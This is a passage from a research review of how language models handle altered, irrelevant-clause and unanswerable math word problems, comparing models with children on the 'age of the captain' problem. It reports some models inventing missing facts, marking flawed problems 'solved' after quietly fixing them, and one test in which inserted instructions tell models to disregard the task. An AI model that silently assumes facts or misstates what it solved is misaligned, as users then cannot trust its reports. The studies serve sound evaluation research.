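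| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.133 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.239 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.046 |

Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average if the edits affected no model. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

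One hundred seed problems are too few to detect a small drop, so a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average across all 20. These 19 drops are not independent evidence, because many of the models are related and all were tested on the same seeds. If those seeds happen to be easier than their variants, every model will seem to get worse.

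### Larger numbers in the variants

The seeds may be easier. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template about toys cannot reproduce its own seed, because it draws the total from 100 to 500 and the seed's total is 62. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with smaller ones. This 4.5-point gap is for a single template, but it is close to the 5.9 points the model lost overall.

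Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely, because models such as Gemma2-9b add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But small error rates accumulate over several steps. In their check, 98.9% of that model's written calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. At those rates, the model would get four calculations in a row right 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic, a difference of more than 2 points.

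Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the seeds and the variants, and confirmed that the variants have larger ones. The two distributions differ by at most 12 percentage points. To measure the effect on accuracy, they added the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. The total for the toy problem is 5.1 with its original numbers (31, 8, 9 and 62) and 7.4 in the variant with 71, 47, 30 and 238. For Phi-2, each additional point multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so this variant would have about half the odds of its seed.

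When number size was taken into account, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic mistakes should not count as failures of reasoning. But one answer can contain both kinds of error, as when Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, then subtracted 238 from the result and concluded that the problem contained an error.

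### Why individual models did worse

Długosz and colleagues then changed the eight solved examples before each problem. One new format only reworded the solutions, and another listed the given quantities first. Two more had the model write a Python program, so the computer does the arithmetic.

Phi-2's 20-point drop disappeared when it wrote programs to solve the problems. In the simpler of the two formats, it solved 63.0% of the seed problems and 66.6% of the variants. Its main weakness was therefore probably arithmetic, although the solved examples it was given had also changed.

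Gemma-2b's drop in accuracy from the seeds to the variants disappeared when it had to list the quantities first, mostly because it did worse on the seeds. Compared with the reworded format, its accuracy fell from 21.0% to 12.0% on the seeds and rose from 10.9% to 14.5% on the variants. These figures give little support to the researchers' suggestion that the model has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to what. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer in the two formats without programs, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of following an unfamiliar format while solving a problem.

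Only Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. Their accuracy dropped significantly only with the usual solved examples, and larger numbers did not explain the drops. Długosz and colleagues reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, and they concede that such models may just be very sensitive to format. Gemma-2-9b solved 71.2% of the variants when it listed the quantities first, 10 points more than with the usual examples. It could therefore solve many of the problems it had missed.

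### How many problems have to flip

Comparing each variant with its own seed can reveal smaller drops in accuracy. Only problems that a model gets right in one version and wrong in the other affect the size of the drop. If the edits have no effect, either version of such a problem is equally likely to be the one the model gets right.

Suppose that five problems flip, all from right to wrong. The chance of five flips in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% limit. With six flips it is 3.1%. Six problems must therefore break before the drop can be told from chance, and more are needed if the edits also turn some wrong answers into right ones:

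| Problems fixed | Problems that must break | Drop among 100 problems | Drop among 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 15 | 10 points | 1.0 point |
| 10 | 23 | 13 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 36 | 16 points | 1.6 points |

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants and their seed problems. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the seeds to 96.6% on the variants. The model solved the seed but not the variant in 18 cases (1.8%), and the variant but not the seed in 5. If these changes were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The same 1.3-point drop would not be significant if it came from 33 problems lost and 20 gained.

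The model did no better when it wrote code. Its score dropped 1.7 points when it wrote one program per problem, with 31 right answers becoming wrong and 14 wrong answers becoming right. Its score dropped 1.4 points when it wrote and ran code one step at a time, with 25 becoming wrong and 11 becoming right. The differences between the three methods were not significant (p = 0.096).

The flips were not independent, however, because the 1,000 variants came from only 100 seeds. In one problem, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". Both coding methods solved the seed almost every time but missed 9 of its 11 variants. Without these nine, writing one program would have broken 22 problems and fixed 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The problem's wording is also ambiguous, since "the number of cannolis"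 could mean the 60 that Allan bought or the 100 he then had.

Under step-by-step reasoning, 18 problems broke, but Kutakh does not report how many seeds they came from. If they came from five or fewer, the drop could be due to chance even if every one of those seeds got harder. Resampling whole templates, as Długosz and colleagues did, accounts for this.

Some of the model's apparent mistakes may come from errors in the answer key. In one problem, Pat is filling a 111-foot flower bed with flowers that are 12 inches wide, leaving 1.5 feet between them. She has 17 flowers and buys the rest at $6 each. The expected answer is $342, or (111 / 1.5 - 17) × 6, which ignores the width of the flowers. All three methods consistently answered about $162, which Kutakh treats as a failure to understand the problem. But $162 is what Pat would pay if each flower took up 2.5 feet, so that 44 fit in the bed.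 The correct answer is $168, because the last flower needs no gap after it and 45 fit exactly.

### Whether the irrelevant clauses were irrelevant

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the irrelevant-clause experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the original GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 variants. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original paper.

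Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and accepted only 117 of the 945. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change his total. An accepted clause described a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem where the buyer wanted fewer. On the problems with accepted clauses, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A second, less strict auditor accepted 36% of the clauses, and the result was the same.

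The test used the version of GPT-4o that was available when the original paper appeared, so better models cannot explain the difference. The choice of clauses mattered more. But the auditors were also language models, and if a clause misleads one model, another may also classify it as relevant, so the filter could have removed the clauses that expose a real weakness. Asking people to solve the rejected problems would help show whether it did.

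Some of the original errors are hard to defend as reasonable readings. One GSM-NoOp problem gives the current prices of school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The model o1-preview took 10% off. The kiwi problem is more debatable. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argues that a reader may assume their size matters, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention it.

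### Edits of increasing strength

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, edited the same 100 seeds in seven ways, each at five levels. A language model wrote the edited problems, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them, which left 4,473. Six kinds of edit should leave the answer unchanged. The table compares accuracy on the unedited seeds with a weighted accuracy in which heavily edited problems count for more, in percent:

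| Model | Unedited | Paraphrased | Typing errors | Irrelevant sentences | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 47.2 | 72.9 | 56.1 |

Irrelevant sentences seriously affected only GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that not all language models have this weakness. Conflicting instructions lowered every model's score. Some of these instructions tell the model to use the wrong operation or disregard the original task, so a model may answer wrongly because it followed them, even if it could solve the problem.

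Across all seven kinds of edit, accuracy at the highest level was 41% to 65%. Much of the drop in accuracy comes from the seventh kind, which makes the problem unanswerable. At the highest level, this edit gives the problem an impossible premise, which three of the four models pointed out in only 7% or 8% of cases.

There is less evidence on stronger models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MathQA. Of the changes to individual words, such as typing errors or extra spaces, the most harmful lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 9.3 points and Opus's by 6.5. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by 5.7 and 0.4 points. The models had to answer with a letter and GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, so these results may not apply to word problems solved step by step.

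Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model that any of these studies tested on word problems, was no longer among the strongest by late 2026. GSM-Symbolic can do little to distinguish between stronger models, because even Haiku 4.5 missed only 34 of 1,000 variants, and some of those misses may be due to errors in the answer key. Haiku 4.5's training data may also have included the variants, which were already public.

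### Shortcuts that survive new numbers

Changing the numbers in a problem can show that a model memorized the answer, but not that it memorized the method. Every basic GSM-Symbolic variant has the same solution steps as its seed, so a model that has seen the published solution to the toy problem could solve all 50 variants by adding the three known amounts and subtracting the sum from the total. The copying program SIM reused equations in much the same way.

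Adding clauses to a problem changes the calculations it needs, so these versions better test whether a model is only putting new numbers into a remembered solution. GPT-4o solved 88% of the problems with two more clauses and o1-preview solved 94%, so both must have done more than that.

Golsefid's six kinds of answer-preserving edits also keep the original numbers, so a model that has memorized the answer to a seed problem could still get the edited version right. The high scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash show that these models tolerate changes in wording, but don't rule out memorization.

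A solver that ignores the question can still answer correctly when only the names and numbers change, because every variant of a template asks for the same quantity. Adding an irrelevant clause would detect a solver that uses every number, but not one that has learned to ignore such clauses and still ignores the question. Detecting that second solver requires a different question about the same story, as in some of SVAMP's variants.

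## How language models respond when the question does not fit the story

Another way to detect a solver that ignores the question is to ask a question that can't be answered from the story. A solver that uses only the story and its numbers will calculate a result anyway. The best-known example is the "age of the captain" problem, in which a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and the solver is asked how old the captain is. Gustave Flaubert sent his sister an early version in 1841, in which the ship had a cargo of cotton, a broken mast and 12 passengers.

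### How children answer

A team at IREM Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching, gave the problem to 97 pupils aged about 7 to 9 (*Quel est l'âge du capitaine?*, 1980). Of these, 76 used the numbers of animals to calculate the captain's age. The researchers had expected children to check whether the numbers were relevant to the question.

The team then gave similar problems to 289 pupils and asked what they thought of them. By the team's count, 127 of the 171 younger pupils took the problems seriously, but only 23 of the 118 older pupils, aged about 9 to 11, did.

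Some of the children who answered had doubts. One wrote that the captain was 26, but admitted not seeing the connection between sheep and a captain. In a class of 28, nine pupils said they couldn't find the age of a captain with 36 sheep, 10 of which fall into the water. The same nine then calculated that a teacher with 7 rows of 4 tables was 28 years old, and one of them called this problem less silly than the other. A pupil who divided 125 sheep by 5 dogs to get a shepherd's age of 25 explained that the sum, 130, and the difference, 120, were too big.

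These children paid attention to the question, since they cared whether the result was a believable age. They seem to have assumed that the numbers in an exercise must lead to the answer. When the researchers told one child that 20 was obviously not the child's real age, the child blamed them for not giving the right numbers.

The Grenoble team suspected that textbooks encourage this assumption. They quote a textbook problem in which the French armies won 624 battles in 26 years, and students have to work out how many they won each year.

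### Questions swapped between stories

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) used SVAMP, Patel and colleagues' set of edited problems, to make a similar test for language models. They shuffled which question went with which story, checked the results by hand, and kept 300 combinations that had no answer. In one, Paco has 26 salty and 17 sweet cookies and eats some of each, and the question is "How many pencils does she have?"

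For a second test, they took GSM8K problems with two or three numbers, deleted one number at random from each, and discarded the problems that were still solvable, which left 582. One of these asks for the original price of a book that Kyle bought for $19.50, but the discount has been deleted.

GPT-4o judged from the last two paragraphs of each response whether the response stated that the information was insufficient. The table gives the abstention rates of six models, in percent. The last column shows how often they wrongly abstained on the complete GSM8K problems.

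| Model | SVAMP, question swapped | GSM8K, number removed | GSM8K, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 46.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 99.0 | 54.5 | 0.5 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 55.7 | 0.3 |
| o3-mini | 93.0 | 23.7 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.3 | 16.5 | 0.2 |
| S1.1-32B | 57.0 | 16.0 | 0.2 |

A solver that ignored the question would never abstain on the swapped problems, so most of these models must have used the question. The lowest abstention rate among the 12 models was 56.3%, for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Even that rate may make failures look more common than they were, because any number counted as an answer, including 0, which is not an absurd reply when the question asks about pencils and the story doesn't mention any.

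However, the swapped questions are easy to detect. The word "pencils" does not occur in the story about cookies, so a model could find the mismatch by comparing words, without working out what happens. Questions about the same objects as the story would often have been answerable, and the manual check would have removed those.

In the second test, the question still fits the story. To notice that Kyle's discount is missing, a reader has to plan the calculation and look for each number it needs. This probably explains much of the drop in abstention. A model that had memorized the original GSM8K problem might also recall the missing number, which could not happen with a new combination of story and question.

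All the models in these tests date from early 2025 or before, so the rates do not describe current ones.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

The models that abstained least often were reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. DeepSeek R1 used an average of 3,246 tokens (words or parts of words) on the GSM8K problems with a missing number, compared with 1,226 on the complete ones. GPT-4o used about 200 on either kind.

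Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check each step of the reasoning for doubts about whether the problem could be solved. R1's reasoning contained such doubts on 95.5% of the problems with a missing number, on average by the second step, but R1 abstained on only 16.5%. In the problem about Kyle's book, its reasoning included a statement that no discount was mentioned, followed by the possibility of assuming one of 25%. The rates of doubt cover only unanswerable problems, so they don't show how often the same doubts appeared in R1's reasoning about sound ones.

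A child in Kaplinsky's *How old is the shepherd* responded in a similar way. Asked the shepherd's age and given 125 sheep and 5 dogs, the child calculated 120, then said there wasn't enough information, then guessed 90. Kaplinsky thought the child was uncomfortable with having no answer.

Training can make models more likely to answer problems that have no answer. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on solvable problems, rewarding each correct answer. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score for suitable responses on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 33.5 to 8.8.

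This score ranks asking for the missing fact highest, followed by giving the answer as a formula with an unknown, and then declining to answer. Answering from a stated assumption ranks lower, and inventing the fact without saying so ranks lowest. When Tong and colleagues made about 30% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded responses by this ranking, the model scored 51.5 on UMWP and 91.5% on GSM8K. The test score favors this model because it uses the same categories as the reward, but that doesn't explain why training on answers alone lowered the score.

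Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether a problem is solvable. They tested it on mathematics problems from high-school to olympiad level, which are much harder than those in SVAMP. On unsolvable problems in English, Gemma-4-31B's written responses agreed with the probe in 27% of cases under an ordinary prompt and in 76% when the prompt allowed "unsolvable" as an answer.

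The model may therefore have had information about solvability that did not appear in its output. But a probe can find information that a model does not use, and the prompt may have led the model to check more carefully.

### Hand-coded answers to 287 problems

An abstention rate divides responses into only two groups, whereas Strohmaier and colleagues used five categories. They gave each of 287 problems to five OpenAI models five times, saying only that it was a mathematical word problem. One researcher coded all 7,175 answers by hand, and a second coder checked 8% of them, with good agreement.

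Of the 287 problems, 213 were standard exercises, and o3 solved all of them in all five runs. The rest were of three kinds:

- Contextual problems (27) require knowledge of the real world, like the one about cutting planks.
- Weird problems (20) have a solution but an unrealistic story, such as one about the number of female unicorns in Scotland.
- Nonsensical problems (27) lack necessary information or describe something impossible. The captain's age is one of them.

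The researchers accepted a response to a nonsensical problem if the model declined to solve it or corrected it with a sensible assumption. All five models declined in about a third of cases, mostly on problems like the one about the captain's age. o3 calculated an answer without comment in 29% of cases. In another 16%, it noted that something was odd but still calculated with the given numbers.

Some comments were brief. GPT-4.1 wrote that it was unusual for Jill to have -3 peaches, then continued its answer. In another problem, o3 multiplied weekly savings of $275 by the 1,181 weeks of a harvest season and answered $324,775, without mentioning that the season would last almost 23 years.

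The models also struggled with the contextual problems. In one, the task is to find how many 1.5-meter pieces of rope a man must tie together to stretch between poles 12 meters apart. Eight pieces are not enough, because the knots use up some of the rope. Only one of the five models' 25 answers was right, and it came from GPT-5.

### What a SVAMP score near 92% means

The models' shares of acceptable answers, in percent, were:

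| Model | SVAMP | GSM8K | Classic problems that test sense-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.6 | 82.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.6 | 96.8 | 71.8 |
| o3 | 91.6 | 98.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 92.4 | 98.0 | 80.0 |

The four newer models all scored between 91% and 94% on SVAMP, although they improved on the classic problems. All the models did better on GSM8K than on SVAMP, even though GSM8K problems need more steps.

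The explanation is probably in SVAMP itself. Strohmaier and colleagues drew 100 problems from it at random and expected them all to be standard exercises, but found 9 nonsensical and 17 weird ones. This sample is consistent with a nonsensical share of 5% to 16% in the whole set.

o3 answered 100 problems five times each, so its score of 91.6% means that 458 of its 500 answers were acceptable. Of the 500 answers, 455 were to the 91 problems that are not nonsensical. If o3 got all of those right, only 3 of its 45 answers to the nonsensical SVAMP problems were acceptable. If it made mistakes on some of the 91, more than 3 were acceptable.

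On that assumption, the nine SVAMP problems account for about two thirds of o3's unacceptable answers to nonsensical problems, though they are only a third of those problems. Most of the other problems are classics written to be absurd, and o3 may have learned about some of them from its training data. It seems to have given unacceptable answers more often to ordinary exercises with accidental flaws.

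Most researchers score answers against SVAMP's own answer key, which changes the result. Suppose that the key gives the intended calculation for each nonsensical problem, and that two models make no mistakes on the other 91. One calculates an answer to everything, while the other declines the nine nonsensical problems. Their scores, in percent, would be:

| Model | Hand coding | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
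| Calculates every answer | 91 | 100 |
| Declines nonsensical problems | 100 | 91 |

Either model can therefore score about 91%, depending on the scoring method. Grading against an answer key penalizes models that object to flawed problems. Small differences between high scores on SVAMP may reflect how models treat its errors more than how well they solve word problems.

### Invented facts in the question

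A fact missing from the story can also appear in the question. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added invented facts to the questions of GSM8K problems. One story, for example, involved 14 items but no prices. In one version, the question was "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" A model replied that it could not determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. In the other version, the question included the fact that Jones sells each item for $3. The model calculated 14 × 3 = 42 and did not mention that the price was missing from the story.

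Madiraju tested four small and medium-sized models, with 150 problems in each condition. The table shows the results for invented facts about a person in the story, in percent:

| Model | Objected, useless fact | Objected, usable fact | Answered, useless fact | Answered, usable fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3 | 55.3 | 36.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3 | 47.3 | 46.7 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7 | 74.0 | 18.7 | 40.0 |
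| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7 | 78.7 | 23.3 | 48.7 |

A model could object and still answer, so some responses count in both groups. A program classified the responses by looking for typical phrases, and Madiraju checked only 40 by hand.

The models objected less often when they could use the invented fact. Madiraju concludes that they check whether they have enough information to calculate with, and pay less attention to whether the story supports that information. But the two questions also differ in that the one about Ohio, unlike the one with the price, has no answer. Nobody told the models to reject facts that appeared only in the question, and Madiraju acknowledges that accepting a price from the person who asks is cooperative in ordinary conversation.

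By that standard, it is more surprising that the models objected to about half or more of the questions with a usable fact, because a child who hears "given that each costs $3" should multiply by 3.

Two other results are harder to defend as cooperation. Madiraju changed an intermediate number in a partly worked solution so that it contradicted the problem, and Gemma-4-E2B pointed out the contradiction only 34% of the time. The model reached the correct answer in 22.5% of cases when the wrong number was in the middle of the solution, compared with 77.5% when the number was missing. In a separate test with encyclopedia passages, models sometimes claimed that an invented fact came from the passage, even though accepting a fact for the sake of argument is no reason to misstate its source.

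### Models of late 2026

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) ran a similar test with engineering problems far harder than school exercises. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and one in which a changed number or assumption makes the situation impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward.

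The models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve", with no warning that some were flawed. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems. Several older or smaller models did much worse, including Opus 4.8 with 7 rejections, Sonnet 5 with 3 and Haiku 4.5 with 2. Calculating ability doesn't fully explain the differences. GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems than Opus 4.8 on a separate set of 25 sound ones (16 versus 19), but it rejected 28 of the flawed problems.

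Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 flawed problems between them, although they described the flaw in all 12 responses. In 11 cases, the model solved a corrected version and marked the original "solved". For the beam, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set it aside and calculated how far the end lifts. A program that reads only the status would miss the flaw described in the full response.

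Sonnet 5 failed in a different way. In 14 of the 30 flawed problems, it ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion, taking the gauge reading as confirmation that the end of the beam had stayed down. It misread the situation in these cases, regardless of how readily it would object to a flaw it had recognized.

Yang and Wang later retested four models and replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed", which also required the model to name the defect and give a reason. They did not tell the models to look for flaws. The numbers of problems were:

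| Model | Flawed ones rejected, "cannot solve" | Flawed ones rejected, "flawed" | Sound ones solved, "cannot solve" | Sound ones solved, "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

A single run can be misleading. Opus 5 rejected 12 flawed problems in the retest, but it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the same "cannot solve" option. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model had changed or its results varied that much between runs. Recent models failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 cases, and eight of those involved the beam problems, where ignoring one gauge reading is a natural fix.

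A broader test, BullshitBench, contains 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models accepted at least half of such questions until the third quarter of 2025, when Claude models began to challenge more than 70%. According to Arena, a site that compares language models, the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series did far better than all other providers' models. One of the three models that judged the answers was a Claude model, which may have affected the gap.

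### Failure to make sense, or cooperation

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models do not make sense of word problems. They argue that a model generates likely tokens one after another without building a picture of the situation, and so makes the same kinds of mistakes as children who use direct translation.

Strohmaier and colleagues' own results make it doubtful that models ignore the real world because of how they generate text. On contextual problems, the share of answers that took the real world into account rose from 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85% for o3. In a problem about Christmas cards, for example, o3 reasoned that sales would fall to about zero after December. Both models generate one token at a time, so that cannot explain why o3 did so much better. The researchers also expect that models would improve with training or prompts that encouraged them to consider the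 real world.

The other possible explanation is that a model answers the question the problem's writer probably meant to ask, as people often do when a worksheet contains a careless mistake. If this were the whole explanation, a model given a clear way to object should reject more flawed problems and still solve the sound ones. In Yang and Wang's retest, all four models rejected more flawed problems, but only Opus 5 did so without solving fewer sound ones.

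The word "flawed" in the new answer format may have prompted models to check for flaws, as well as allowing them to object. Most of Opus 4.8's original misses did not mention the flaw, yet it rejected every flawed problem when it could use that label. A stronger hint can also make a model worse at answerable questions. When Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%.

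Cooperation explains some errors better than others. The nonsensical SVAMP problems were meant as ordinary exercises, so it is easy to guess what calculation the writer wanted. The question about pencils in the story about Paco's cookies has no intended answer, so a model that calculates one from the cookies is failing to understand the problem, not cooperating. Sonnet 5's mistake about the beam is also a failure to understand.

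Even when a calculation is a reasonable guess at what the writer wanted, the model can mention the flaw. It could give $324,775 as the total savings and add that no harvest season lasts 23 years. Whether models add such remarks depends partly on habits that accuracy does not measure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) inserted irrelevant sentences, stray numbers or a friend's wrong answer into GSM8K problems. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 96.1% and 96.9% of the altered problems. Claude explicitly dismissed the added material in 75% of its responses, and GPT-4o in 13%.

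A model often cannot tell from the text whether a flaw is a mistake or the point of the exercise. Wu reports in *26 sheep + 10 goats = a lot of flak* that a primary school in the Chinese city of Nanchong put the captain's age problem in a fifth-grade exam. After people complained online, the education authorities defended it as a test of critical thinking. One pupil answered that the captain should be at least 18, using knowledge about captains and none of the numbers in the problem.
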